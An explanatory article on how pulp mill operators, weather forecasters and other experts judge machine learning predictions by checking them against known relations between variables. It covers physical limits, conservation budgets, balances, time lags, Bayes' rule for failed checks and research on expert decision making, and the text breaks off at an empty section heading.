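# How domain experts use known relations between variables to judge machine learning predictions

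## What operators and experts are asked to judge, and what trust means here

Specialists in many fields now have to decide whether to act on a machine learning model's prediction before anyone knows the true value. A typical case is the control room of a pulp mill. The mill cooks wood in a large vessel, the digester, to remove lignin, the substance that binds the fibres together. Operators track the kappa number, which indicates how much lignin remains in the pulp. *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the ideal kappa number is 30 and values between 27 and 32 are acceptable. An early estimate is useful because the cook is slow. In *Modelling of pulp characteristics in kraft cooking*, Murtovaara, Leiviskä and colleagues (2004) found that kappa can be estimated from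 measurements of the cooking liquor long before the cook ends.

According to Zhang and colleagues, when the process becomes unstable, the operator has to work out whether the kappa number will stay within the desired range and, if not, which settings to change to bring it back. A model's forecast is relevant to both questions. The operator can accept the forecast or go by experience instead, and either choice has consequences before the true kappa number is known.

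A forecaster at the US National Weather Service faces a similar decision when a new hail product appears on the screen. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) showed forecasters one such product in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*. It gives the probability of severe hail, meaning stones at least 2.54 cm across, up to 36 hours ahead. Forecasters call such output "guidance", whether it comes from a physics-based simulation, a statistical method or machine learning. They consult it and then must issue their own forecast before the hail falls.

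### How a prediction model works and why it can fail silently

A prediction model of this kind is a formula with many adjustable parts. It takes input values x₁, …, xₙ, such as temperatures, flows and chemical concentrations in the digester, and computes an output ŷ = f(x₁, …, xₙ), here the predicted kappa number. To train the model, developers collect past cases with known inputs and true values, and a program adjusts f until its outputs are close to the true values on average. The trained model then computes predictions from new readings. The hail product uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, and the model combines the outputs of all the trees into one probability. Engineers in industry call a model a "soft sensor" when it estimates a quality that is hard to measure directly with instruments.

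The formula does not check whether its inputs are true or whether the present case resembles the past ones. It returns a number either way, and the display does not show whether that number is bad.

Faulty sensors are the simplest cause of bad predictions. If deposits build up on a probe, its reading can freeze, and the model then computes today's kappa from yesterday's value. Mistakes in handling the data can also cause bad predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that their prototype paired some sensors with the wrong descriptions, both in the model and on the interface, but they found this too late to fix it before their tests.

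A model can also be used in conditions that its training data did not contain, as when a mill changes to another species of wood or a storm grows stronger than any in the training years. McGovern's slides on research with forecasters, *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, include among forecasters' concerns that machine learning products may miss extreme or rare events because their training data contain so few. Industrial models have the same weakness. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, list stability in changing plant conditions among the problems that remain after years of progress on accuracy.

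Accidental correlations are harder to notice. Suppose operators added more cooking chemical whenever they saw kappa rising. More chemical removes more lignin and so lowers kappa, but in the mill's records high doses and high kappa numbers occur together. A model trained on those records may learn to predict a high kappa from a high dose. Its forecasts will be quite good as long as operators keep this habit. If someone raises the dose for another reason, the model will predict a rise in kappa even though the extra chemical lowers it.

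Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, distinguish four steps at which trust in an analysis can break down: the choice of data to stand for the real question, the translation into mathematics, the algorithm, and the computer code. The three causes above arise mainly in the choice and quality of data. An operator on shift usually cannot inspect any of the four steps. Broderick and colleagues also point out that every study is done before the decision it informs, so somebody has to trust that the result still applies.

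### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Trustworthiness is how much a system, or a single prediction, deserves to be depended on. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's estimate of trustworthiness, which can be too high or too low. For example, an operator may think highly of a model whose main sensor failed an hour ago, and a forecaster may think poorly of a new product that would have worked well all season.

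Trusting a model is different from acting on a particular prediction. An operator can trust a model in general and still disregard one forecast, or distrust it and follow a forecast anyway because the shift is busy. Appropriate reliance means following correct predictions and disregarding wrong ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) arrange the four possible cases in a grid in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* They call the two good outcomes "appropriate trust" because their definition of trust includes the willingness to act.

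The pulp mill illustrates all four. Suppose the model forecasts that kappa will stay at 30 for the next few hours if nobody changes the settings. Following the forecast then means leaving the settings alone.

| The forecast is | The operator | Result | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | follows it and leaves the settings alone | The pulp stays on target | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | doubts it and changes the settings | A steady process leaves the acceptable band | Undertrust |
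| Wrong: kappa is rising towards 35 | follows it and leaves the settings alone | Pulp with too much lignin leaves the digester | Overtrust |
| Wrong: kappa is rising towards 35 | doubts it and corrects the cook | The pulp stays within the band | Appropriate reliance |

Older research on automation uses related terms for the two errors, "misuse" for relying on a system too much and "disuse" for neglecting a useful one.

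An operator deciding whether to accept a prediction does not yet know whether it is correct, so the decision can be placed in the grid only afterwards. One good result proves little, since a person who rejects everything will be right whenever the model is wrong. In their experiment, Yang and colleagues used a classifier that identified plant species from leaves with 71% accuracy. A user who accepted every answer would be wrong on about 29 leaves in 100, while one who rejected every answer would avoid those errors but also reject 71 correct identifications. Appropriate reliance can therefore be judged only over many cases, by whether a person rejects wrong predictions more often than right ones. This also means that making people trust a model more is not an improvement in itself.

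If the guidance gives a 30% chance of severe hail and none falls, the guidance was not necessarily wrong. Forecasters need many cases to tell whether severe hail follows 30% forecasts about 30% of the time. On the day, a forecaster can still judge whether 30% is reasonable for the current state of the atmosphere.

### Can developers build trustworthiness into a model?

Researchers disagree about what trustworthiness is. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats it as a property of the system, and trust as an attitude that users may adopt towards the system. On this view, how much users trust a system may not match how trustworthy it is.

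Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025), in *(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, start from the user instead. The team of social scientists, meteorologists and AI specialists reviewed research on trust between people, trust in automation, and risk. They conclude that trustworthiness in practice is perceptual, meaning that users assess whether, when and to what extent a model's output is trustworthy, even if the developers have met every standard for trustworthy AI. They also conclude that it depends on context, so the same person may judge and use the same model differently when time is short or when a mistake would have very serious consequences. Developers therefore cannot fully guarantee trustworthiness or build it entirely into a model. McGovern, a co-author, concludes that working on both the technology and its prospective users is more likely to produce tools that people find trustworthy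 and use.

This is a persuasive account of how tools come into use or fail to. Certification alone does not make a forecaster consult a product, and a product that suits a quiet afternoon may be useless during an outbreak of severe storms. However, trustworthiness cannot be only a matter of perception. If it were, nobody could overtrust a model. A frozen sensor makes the kappa forecast a poor basis for action whatever the operator believes. It therefore helps to distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, as *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) does. It argues that people can reasonably rely on a system's outputs, or reject them, only if they assess the system's trustworthiness accurately.

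Context still matters after this correction, even for actual trustworthiness. Suppose a model's forecasts are typically off by up to two kappa units. When it predicts 29.5, the true value should lie between 27.5 and 31.5, inside the acceptable band, so the error does no harm. When it predicts 31, the true value may be 33, so the operator has good reason to look for more evidence, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases. Singh and Mayer argue in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* that nobody can judge an AI system's trustworthiness in isolation from the organisation that uses it. In a mill, that organisation would include the people who clean and calibrate the probes.

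### Grounds for relying on a prediction

An expert who cannot inspect a model's workings still has several kinds of evidence for judging it. Interviews by Cains and colleagues give some idea of how much each kind matters. Sixteen forecasters read about a new product, either the hail guidance or similar guidance on storm type, and sorted each piece of information by whether it raised, lowered or did not affect how trustworthy they found the product.

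**Past scores.** Forecast verification, which means scoring past forecasts against what happened, raised perceived trustworthiness for 14 of the 16 forecasters, more than any other item that all of them saw. The other two felt they had too little information to interpret the statistics. Scores are probably the best evidence about a model in general, but they are averages, and the expert has to decide about one case. One example is a 2024 trial at the Hazardous Weather Testbed, where US forecasters and researchers try out new tools. According to McGovern, participants compared week-ahead forecasts from the GFS, the main American physics-based global model, with those from three AI models. The GFS had the highest average rating and came first on 11 of 20 days, but a forecaster could not have used the overall ranking to predict which days those would be. Rare events also leave the fewest past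 forecasts to score, and decisions about them often matter most.

Some models give a confidence level for each prediction, as a probability or a range. But the model computes this confidence from the same inputs and assumptions as the prediction, so a broken sensor can make both wrong. Broderick and colleagues describe an example from their forecast of the 2020 US presidential election for *The Economist*. Some of the forecast's ranges looked implausible, which led the team to flaws in its assumptions about how results in different states vary together. They noticed some of these errors only after publication, and had to revise the model and explain the changes publicly.

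Information about the developers raised perceived trustworthiness for 11 of the 16 forecasters, partly because people with operational forecasting experience had worked on the products. It made no difference to the other five. In the 2024 trial, participants rated knowing the developers as the least important of the factors they were asked about. A developer's good reputation may be a reason to try a tool, but it doesn't help forecasters decide which of the tool's forecasts to trust.

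**Agreement with other models.** Seven of the forecasters saw the hail guidance next to the hail outlook of the Storm Prediction Center, the national centre for severe storm forecasts. Four of them found the guidance more trustworthy after the comparison, and the other three did not change their view. Agreement is informative to the extent that the sources are independent, and often they are not. All three AI models in the 2024 trial started from the GFS's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. An error in that estimate would have affected all three and the GFS itself, so their agreement could not have ruled out such an error.

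Operators can also judge a prediction by checking it against variable relations, which are known dependences between measured or predicted quantities. They check whether the prediction and the other values can all be true together. For example, cooler cooking removes less lignin. If the digester has been cooling for two hours with no other change, and the model forecasts a falling kappa number, meaning less lignin left in the pulp, the forecast is inconsistent with the temperature trend. The operator can see this well before the cook is over, without knowing the model's track record or how it works.

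Unlike past scores and reputation, this check applies to a single case. Stated confidence and agreement between models do too, but their standard of comparison is a model's output, while the standard here is the expert's own knowledge of the process. Operators already work in a similar way when a process variable drifts. Zhang and colleagues observed them plotting related variables in one graph and looking back as far as eight hours for the one that had deviated. The check depends on accurate readings. If the model and the operator both rely on the same stuck thermometer, the forecast may be consistent with the temperature reading even though both are wrong.

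## Relations between variables and what a broken one shows

A forecast of falling kappa from a cooling digester breaks a known relation, which gives the operator a reason to doubt it. The strength of that reason depends on the relation. If a forecast gives a peak gust weaker than the average wind over the same ten minutes, one of the two numbers must be wrong, because a peak cannot be lower than an average. If it gives precipitation from a cloudless sky, one of the two values is probably wrong, but Zahumenský (2004), in *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations*, a proposal to the World Meteorological Organization, notes that snow pellets can fall with no cloud cover. An expert can conclude more from a broken relation when true values rarely break it, so limits are the strictest relations and mere co-occurrence is the loosest.

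### Limits, conservation and balance

A limit is a bound that one quantity sets on another. The dew point is the temperature at which dew forms as air cools. It cannot be higher than the air temperature, because the excess water would already have condensed. Suppose a model forecasts an air temperature of 4 °C and a dew point of 6 °C for the same hour. Converting the pair to relative humidity shows how large the conflict is. The formulas come from *Units for saturation and condensation*, a page by NPL, the UK's National Physical Laboratory:

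relative humidity = 100% × e / eₛ(T)

eₛ(t) = 611.2 × exp[17.62 t / (243.12 + t)]

Here T is the air temperature, e is the pressure of the water vapour in the air, and eₛ(t) is the pressure at which vapour saturates air at t °C, with e and eₛ in pascals. The dew point is the temperature at which the vapour present would just saturate the air, so a dew point of 6 °C means that e = eₛ(6), about 934 Pa. Air at 4 °C is saturated at eₛ(4), about 813 Pa, so the forecast implies a relative humidity of about 115%.

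Vapour pressure is rarely more than 1% above saturation, according to *Water Vapor*, a meteorology textbook chapter (Stull, 2015). At 4 °C, an excess of 1% puts the dew point only 0.14 °C above the air temperature. Rounding cannot explain the forecast either, because an air temperature just under 4.5 °C and a dew point of 5.5 °C would still be about a degree apart.

The 100% limit on relative humidity holds only when the temperature and humidity values come from the same place and time. ClimateCHIP's *Report on Tasmin and Hurs in ISIMIP3b*, a study of temperature and humidity data for climate research, combined each day's average humidity with its lowest temperature. At 3,343 weather stations, the result exceeded 100% in at least one month between 2001 and 2010, but the hourly readings that the study examined never did. Suppose the dew point is 7 °C for sixteen hours, then drops to 4 °C for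 the other eight as the night air cools to 4 °C. The average dew point is 6 °C. Combining that average with the minimum temperature of 4 °C gives a relative humidity of 115%, although the air was never more than saturated.

A conservation relation is a budget. Whatever enters a system, minus whatever leaves it, equals the change in what the system holds. For a reservoir with inflow Q₁, outflow Q₂ and surface area A, the rise in level over a time Δt is

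Δh = (Q₁ − Q₂) Δt / A

With an inflow of 120 m³/s and an outflow of 80 m³/s, the reservoir gains 40 m³ every second. Over six hours, or 21,600 seconds, that adds 864,000 m³, which raises the water level by 0.43 m if the surface area is 2 km². If a model forecasts these flows but a rise of only 0.10 m, its forecast does not account for about 660,000 m³ of water.

Water is conserved, but an expert's budget can leave some of it out. Evaporation of 5 mm a day would lower the water level by only about 1 mm in six hours, whereas an unmeasured stream of 10 m³/s would raise it by 0.11 m. Small gauge errors also matter, because the net gain is a small difference between two larger flows. If each gauge may be off by 5%, the net gain could be anywhere from 30 to 50 m³/s, and the rise from 0.32 to 0.54 m. A forecast rise of 0.50 m is then consistent with the gauge readings, but one of 0.10 m is still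 too low.

Experts also need values for every flow, at short enough intervals. Zu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* that AI ocean models mainly produce daily averages and usually leave out vertical motion, which limits tests of whether they conserve mass. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) had output only every six hours, which was too infrequent to compute meaningful rates of change.

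In an approximate balance, opposing forces nearly cancel, so the quantities that determine them are related. For example, the upward push of air pressure nearly supports the weight of the air. *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (2025) describes this hydrostatic balance as the best satisfied balance in the atmosphere, and very nearly exact for circulations more than 20 km across. Because of it, a layer of air between two pressure levels gets thicker as it warms. Between the 1000 and 500 hPa levels, each degree of warming adds about 20 m, so a forecast that warms the whole layer by 10 °C should also raise its top by about 200 m relative to its base.

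The horizontal counterpart is looser. Air starts to move from high pressure towards low, and the Earth's rotation turns it until, in the ideal case, the two effects cancel and the wind blows along the isobars, the lines of equal pressure. Meteorologists call this ideal wind geostrophic. Stull gives its speed in another chapter of the textbook, *Atmospheric Forces & Winds*, as

G = (1 / ρf) × (Δp / Δd)

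where ρ is the density of the air, Δp is the pressure difference across a distance Δd at right angles to the isobars, and f, which expresses the effect of the rotation, is 1.4584 × 10⁻⁴ × sin(latitude) per second. At 43° latitude f is close to 10⁻⁴. If the pressure changes by 4 hPa (400 Pa) over 200 km and the density is 1.2 kg/m³, then G = 400 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 200,000), or about 17 m/s. In the northern hemisphere the lower pressure should lie to the left of the wind.

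This evidence alone would not show that a forecast of 14 m/s there was wrong. Stull limits the approximation to places where the isobars are fairly straight and to air above the lowest 0.3 to 3 km, because drag from the ground slows the wind below that. Wind around a low is slower than geostrophic. In his example, a geostrophic wind of 10 m/s drops to 8.54 m/s when the radius of curvature is 500 km. With the same equation, the 17 m/s above drops to about 13 m/s. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) also gives heating and acceleration as reasons real winds differ from the geostrophic value.

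An approximate balance therefore needs a tolerance, which should be based on how far good data depart from the balance. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a framework for evaluating machine learning weather models, compares a model's imbalance with the imbalance in a reference dataset and counts the excess. A forecast with no imbalance at all would be suspect, because good data have some. Zu and colleagues also needed a tolerance when checking layers of seawater. Denser water should lie below lighter water, but interpolation can create slight reversals in daily averages. They chose a threshold for strong reversals after looking at the output of a conventional ocean model, and counted only the water beyond it.

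### Looser relations

Experts often know only the direction of an effect. *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (de Bie, Lucic and Haned, 2021) gives an example from a retailer that wanted to predict store sales. Its display showed a new store beside the most similar stores in the training data. The new store was much larger and spent more on advertising, yet the model predicted similar sales. The paper concluded that true sales were probably higher than predicted. Knowing the direction of an effect can tell experts whether a prediction is likely too high or too low, but not by how much. Even that judgment assumes everything else is equal, and a large store with three new competitors nearby might sell no more than a small one.

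A time lag links a change in one quantity to a later change in another. For example, a flood wave travelling down a river at 2 m/s takes five hours to pass between two gauges 36 km apart. A forecast that puts the downstream rise one hour after the upstream rise is therefore hard to believe, while one that keeps the lower gauge flat for the first four hours is plausible. Someone who compared the two gauges at the same moment would wrongly accept the first forecast and reject the second. The lag also varies with the wave's speed, falling to three hours and twenty minutes at 3 m/s.

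Instruments also have lags. Many weather stations calculate the dew point from a thermometer and a humidity sensor inside a protective screen. Zahumenský explains that the screen passes on changes in temperature and water vapour at different speeds, so the calculated dew point can swing sharply when the weather changes fast, even if both sensors are working properly. He therefore recommends allowing a calculated dew point to change by up to 4 °C from one minute to the next, compared with 2 °C for one measured directly.

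Some relations hold well, but only in one regime, meaning one set of conditions. The geostrophic formula is an example. At 5° latitude f is so small that the same 4 hPa over 200 km would imply a wind of about 131 m/s. Nobody should reject a tropical forecast for failing to reach that. The Glossary of Meteorology's entry *geostrophic wind* leaves the quantity undefined along the equator. In a hurricane the wind is so fast and its path so sharply curved that a different balance takes over. The Glossary of Meteorology's entry *cyclostrophic wind* describes it: the pressure force supplies the inward acceleration of air moving in a circle. The wind speed is then

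V = √[(R / ρ) × (Δp / Δd)]

where R is the radius of the circle. If pressure changes by 20 hPa over 20 km at a radius of 30 km, this gives 50 m/s, a believable hurricane wind. At 20° latitude the geostrophic formula would give more than 1,600 m/s for the same pressures. An expert who applies a relation outside its regime can thus reject a good forecast with great confidence and a correct calculation.

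A broken relation is the weakest evidence against a prediction when the two variables have merely moved together in the past and no known mechanism requires them to keep doing so. For example, two digesters fed from the same pile of wood chips may produce similar kappa numbers for months. If the model then predicts 29 for one and 34 for the other, the difference is worth checking, but it may only mean that someone has started feeding the second digester from another pile. Accidental correlations like this can mislead operators as well as models in training.

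Experts can also find useful relations in records. In *New Techniques in Quality Assurance of Hourly Meteorological Data*, Graybeal, DeGaetano and Eggleston checked old American weather observations that clerks had copied from paper. They found that the largest daily gap between air temperature and dew point rises almost in proportion to the difference between the day's highest and lowest temperatures, when both are on a logarithmic scale. No law fixes that ratio for a given day, but the pattern helped them find errors that broke no strict limit.

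### Three ways to make the comparison

An expert can use these relations to check the predicted values alone, a prediction against current readings, or how the model's output changes when its inputs change.

Comparing predicted values with each other requires no observations, so it works for next week as well as for the next hour. Zu and colleagues did this with three AI ocean models. The slope of the sea surface implies a current, much as a pressure difference implies a wind, and they compared the implied current with the one each model forecast. Skyocean had relatively small errors in sea level, but its forecast currents differed from the implied ones by 0.14 to 0.18 m/s, compared with about 0.10 m/s for another model, so accuracy in one variable did not guarantee agreement between two. This check is impossible for a model that forecasts only one variable, such as the kappa number.

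An expert can check a single-output model's forecast against current readings. Suppose the reservoir in the earlier example stands at 41.20 m and a model forecasts 42.60 m in six hours. At the present flows the level would reach only 41.63 m. To rise by 1.40 m, the reservoir would need a net gain of about 130 m³/s instead of 40, or an average inflow near 210 m³/s if the outflow stays the same. The expert can then look for a source of the extra water. If rain radar shows a heavy storm upstream, the forecast may be right, and the present inflow is a poor guide to the next six hours. If the whole catchment is dry, the forecast is much harder to defend. Current readings constrain a forecast less the further ahead it reaches.

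Testing a model's learned response means changing one input by an amount δ, holding the others fixed, and looking at the change in the output:

Δŷ = f(x₁ + δ, x₂, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

An engineer might raise the dose of cooking chemical in the kappa model's inputs and check whether the predicted kappa falls, as it should. A model that had learned the operators' dosing habit instead of the chemical's effect would fail this test.

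This last test concerns the model rather than today's forecast. A model that responds correctly to temperature still gives a bad forecast if its thermometer has failed, so an expert who has examined only the response still has to look at the case at hand. A run of sensible forecasts, in turn, does not show that the model would respond correctly to a deliberate change of chemical dose, because a model with the wrong response to dose can still forecast well while that habit lasts.

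### Finding the value at fault

When values conflict with a relation that applies, at least one of them is wrong, but the relation does not identify which. Zahumenský's checks treat both readings as suspect if a station reports a fully overcast sky and sunshine during the same short period. Similarly, in the forecast of 4 °C with a dew point of 6 °C, the air temperature may be too low or the dew point too high.

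A third variable does not necessarily show which forecast value is wrong. Suppose the model forecasts a relative humidity of 87% along with an air temperature of 4 °C and a dew point of 6 °C. At that humidity, an air temperature of 4 °C implies a dew point of 2 °C, and a dew point of 6 °C implies an air temperature of 8 °C. Because a single relation connects all three values, the expert can keep any two by rejecting the third. To choose, the expert needs evidence from outside that relation, such as a second, independent forecast of the air temperature. If that forecast is 8 °C, it agrees with the dew point and the humidity, which suggests that the 4 °C is wrong.

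Graybeal and colleagues built a procedure around this idea. In their example, a clerk types an air temperature of −5.5 °C as −55 °C. Up to seven checks fail because the value is outside the plausible range, differs sharply from the readings in the hours before and after, and conflicts with the dew point, the air pressure and other entries. The air temperature is involved in all seven failures, and no other entry is involved in more than three. The program marks the temperature "Erroneous" and removes every failure that involved it. No failures remain, so the program clears the other entries.

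When the evidence is tied, the program marks each value involved "Suspect". This happened often. About 9.5% of the hourly records had at least one mark of either kind, but even with many checks, only about 0.4%, or roughly one marked record in 24, had a value marked "Erroneous".

If a prediction conflicts with a current reading, the sensor may be wrong. Some stations measure humidity with a thermometer wrapped in a wet wick. Evaporation cools the thermometer, so it reads lower in drier air. Once the wick dries out, the thermometer shows the ordinary air temperature and the calculated humidity goes to 100%. A forecaster who compares a correct prediction of 70% with that reading will see a large error and may blame the model. *HadISDH land surface multi-variable humidity and temperature record for climate monitoring* (Willett, 2014) lists tests for dried wicks among the checks on humidity data.

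The reading is therefore worth examining before the expert rejects the prediction. Readings that vary too little often reveal a stuck sensor. Zahumenský suggests doubting an air temperature that has varied by less than 0.1 °C in an hour, or a humidity that has varied by less than 1%. He applies the humidity test only below 95%, so it could miss a dried wick that produces a reading of 100% all afternoon.

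### How much a check should change the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how far an expert should revise an estimate when a check fails. Call a prediction "bad" if its error is large enough to lead to a wrong decision, and "good" otherwise. Then

P(bad | fails) = P(fails | bad) P(bad) / [P(fails | bad) P(bad) + P(fails | good) P(good)]

where P(bad | fails) means the probability that a prediction is bad, given that it has failed the check. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of a model's predictions are bad, and that the check fails for 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. A second model has just as many bad predictions, but its errors mostly respect the known relations, so that only 10% of its bad predictions fail. For 1,000 predictions from each model the counts are:

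| | Bad predictions | Good predictions | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, check fails | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| First model, check passes | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Second model, check fails | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Second model, check passes | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |

With the first model, a failed check raises the probability of a bad prediction from 10% to 57%, and a passed check lowers it to 4.5%. Each failure is worth investigating further, but the expert should not discard them all, since 45 of those 105 predictions are good. With the second model, a pass only lowers the probability from 10% to 9.5%, because the check misses nine errors in ten. The consistency of the second model's forecasts is therefore little reason to trust them.

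The stricter a relation is, the fewer good predictions break it. For a hard limit, correctly applied, that share might be 0.1% instead of 5%. If the limit still caught 60% of the bad predictions, a prediction that broke it would have a 98.5% chance of being bad. For a loose co-occurrence that 30% of good predictions break, the chance would be only 18%. In practice, strict limits also tend to miss many errors, since a forecast can be wrong by several degrees and still keep the dew point below the air temperature. An expert who relied on limits alone would seldom raise a false alarm but would overlook many errors.

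Good predictions sometimes fail the check because a sensor is faulty. Suppose the operator takes ten minutes to confirm that the probe is clean and accurate, and this reduces the share of good predictions that fail from 5% to 2%. The check is then considerably more informative: if the first model's prediction fails it, there is a 77% chance that the prediction is bad.

How often the model is wrong also matters. If only 2% of the first model's predictions were bad and the other figures stayed the same, a prediction that failed the check would have about a 20% chance of being bad. When a model is usually right, most alarms from even a decent check will be false.

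How much a second failed check adds to the evidence depends on whether it failed for the same reason as the first. If two checks each have the first model's failure rates and are independent of each other among both good and bad predictions, two failures raise the probability of a bad prediction to 94%. The second failure adds no evidence if both checks use the same faulty thermometer. Graybeal and colleagues accounted for this by treating failures as stronger evidence when they came from different types of check, such as one on the plausible range and another on change over time.

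### Cases that strain the check

If a forecast places a well-formed storm 300 km too far east, comparing the predicted values with each other will not reveal the mistake. The low has the right depth, the winds match the pressure pattern, and the moist air is where such a storm would have it. The geostrophic formula uses the pressure difference between neighbouring points, which stays the same when the entire pattern moves. The Coriolis parameter f depends only on latitude, so it does not change either if the storm moves due east. Even a shift from 43° to 46° latitude would change the geostrophic wind by only about 5%.

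Zu and colleagues found signs of such displacement in their ocean forecasts. One model had large errors in fine detail when they compared each forecast value with the observation at the same point. It did much better when they compared each observation with all the forecast values in a surrounding one-degree by one-degree box. The eddies and fronts seemed realistic but slightly misplaced.

Forecasters can still detect a misplaced storm from current readings, but only once the storm has begun to affect those readings. If the forecast has steady pressure at a western station this morning but the barometer there is falling quickly, the forecaster has reason to move the storm west. Until the storm affects the readings, passing the internal check means only that the forecast's values could occur together. A model that mostly makes this kind of error resembles the second model in the table.

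True values can also break a rule of thumb. *The Relationship between Relative Humidity and the Dewpoint Temperature* gives a simple rule for estimating the dew point, which is to subtract 1 °C from the air temperature for every 5% by which the humidity falls short of 100%. At 20 °C and 80% humidity this gives 16 °C, and the NPL formula gives 16.4. But the rule is for moist air, above 50% humidity. At 30 °C and 30% humidity it gives 16 °C, while the correct dew point is about 10.5. A forecaster who forgot this limit would wrongly conclude that a correct forecast was off by more than five degrees.

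Rules usually cover ordinary conditions, so they raise more false alarms in unusual ones. Zahumenský warns that in extreme weather his limits on sudden changes may flag correct data as suspect. Suppose that in severe weather 30% of predictions are bad, and that the check flags 60% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. By Bayes' rule, a flag then raises the probability that a prediction is bad from 30% to only 39%, so the check helps little when the expert most needs it.

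Relations can also change when people replace or move equipment. A barometer moved 50 m uphill will read about 6 hPa lower. If nobody records the move, every later comparison between pressure and the station's listed elevation will be off by that amount. Graybeal and colleagues found that such moves can set off long runs of failed pressure checks. In a mill, a new pump might deliver 95 litres a second at a setting that used to give 80. An operator who remembers the old figure will doubt a correct forecast of 95. It is more dangerous if the model was also trained on the old pump, because it will forecast 80 and the operator, who expects 80, will accept the wrong forecast.

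Failures of this sort begin on one day and continue, whereas a typing error affects a single hour. Graybeal and colleagues found an example in the records from Columbus, Ohio. From 20 January to 30 September 1935, observers entered the gap between air temperature and dew point in place of the dew point. On a day with an air temperature of 20 °C and a dew point of 12 °C, they would have entered 8, which is a possible dew point and breaks no limit. The team had designed its check on the looser relation, with the day's temperature range, to catch such swaps, but across the whole collection it marked only about 40% of the hourly records in long blocks of them. The team then took the weekly median of the ratio between the two quantities and searched for the point where it shifted. This method placed the shift within a month of the true date. Someone who knows when such a block begins and ends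 can correct it all at once, instead of checking hundreds or thousands of doubtful hours one by one.

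## How experts compare a prediction with what they know

Graybeal and colleagues could run a program over decades of old records, but an operator on shift has to compare a prediction with the readings in a few minutes, usually while doing other work. Psychologists have studied how firefighters, pilots and forecasters make such judgements, mostly without a machine learning prediction. Their theories describe how an expert can form an expectation, notice when something does not fit it, imagine how the situation will develop and look for a cause of the misfit. The expert then keeps, adjusts or rejects the prediction.

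### Expecting a value before seeing the forecast

Suppose the kappa number is 29 and the digester has just cooled by 2 °C. At this mill, each degree of cooling adds about 1.5 units, so the operator expects a kappa number of about 32. If the model then forecasts 28, the operator can easily see the conflict. An operator who sees the 28 first may estimate 29 or 30 instead, because people tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

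Experts often form expectations without calculating. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and asked what the officer had noticed, and why he had acted as he did, at each moment when he could have acted differently.

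The officers rarely described hard choices between options, though the researchers had expected them to. At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action that usually suits it. Klein and colleagues named this process recognition-primed decision making. Officers consciously compared options at only 18 of the points. They estimated that they made 132 of the decisions in less than a minute.

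Tissington (2004), in *Command decisions*, lists what a person gains by recognising a situation: expectancies, plausible goals, relevant cues and typical actions. The expectancies matter most for judging a prediction, and they often include a time. At a fire in a plastics factory, one of the officers in the 1988 study aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water had been reaching the seat of the fire, the smoke would have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It did not, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. He needed to know how quickly water whitens smoke, just as a mill operator needs to know how soon kappa should respond to a change in temperature.

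### Noticing what does not fit

Another officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, and sprayed it. The water had less effect than he expected. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement.

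The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues inferred that he had reacted to a mismatch, since heat, sound and the effect of water normally go together in a house fire. He reacted before he could explain the mismatch or say which of his beliefs was wrong, but leaving the house would do little harm compared with staying on a floor that might give way. An operator who cannot explain a mismatch can also take a simple precaution, such as collecting another pulp sample before changing the cook.

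This case illustrates the consistency check well, but only three of the study's 156 decision points depended on a mismatch. The interviews are therefore much better evidence about how experts recognise familiar situations than about how reliably they notice unfamiliar ones.

A later theory deals more directly with data that don't fit. Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) propose in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* that people trying to make sense of events always start from some viewpoint, however minimal, called a frame. *Data-Frame Theory*, a summary on Klein's website, describes a frame as an explanatory structure that accounts for the data and guides the search for more. People fit data into the frame but also adjust the frame to fit the data. When a reading conflicts with the frame, a person can therefore question the reading or look for a better frame.

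An apartment fire from the 1988 interviews involved both movements. The officer found flames in the basement laundry chute, judged that his crew could contain them, and sent a hose to the second floor. Then he learned that the fire had passed the third floor, and he saw smoke coming from under the roof at the front of the building. He pictured the flames climbing the chute to the fourth floor, hitting the ceiling and spreading along the hall to the front. This new frame explained both the burning chute and the distant smoke. His main goal changed from putting out the fire to rescuing the residents. He called for more crews and ordered that the front stairway, which he had thought little about before, be kept clear.

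In the mill, whether an operator notices a conflict can depend on the frame. An operator who believes the cook is steady may dismiss a half-degree drop in temperature as noise and see nothing wrong with a forecast of constant kappa. A colleague who suspects that the steam supply is failing will take the same drop as an early sign and doubt the forecast. Both readings are defensible until more data arrive, so it helps to ask what the temperature should do next under each explanation.

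### Imagining what would have to happen

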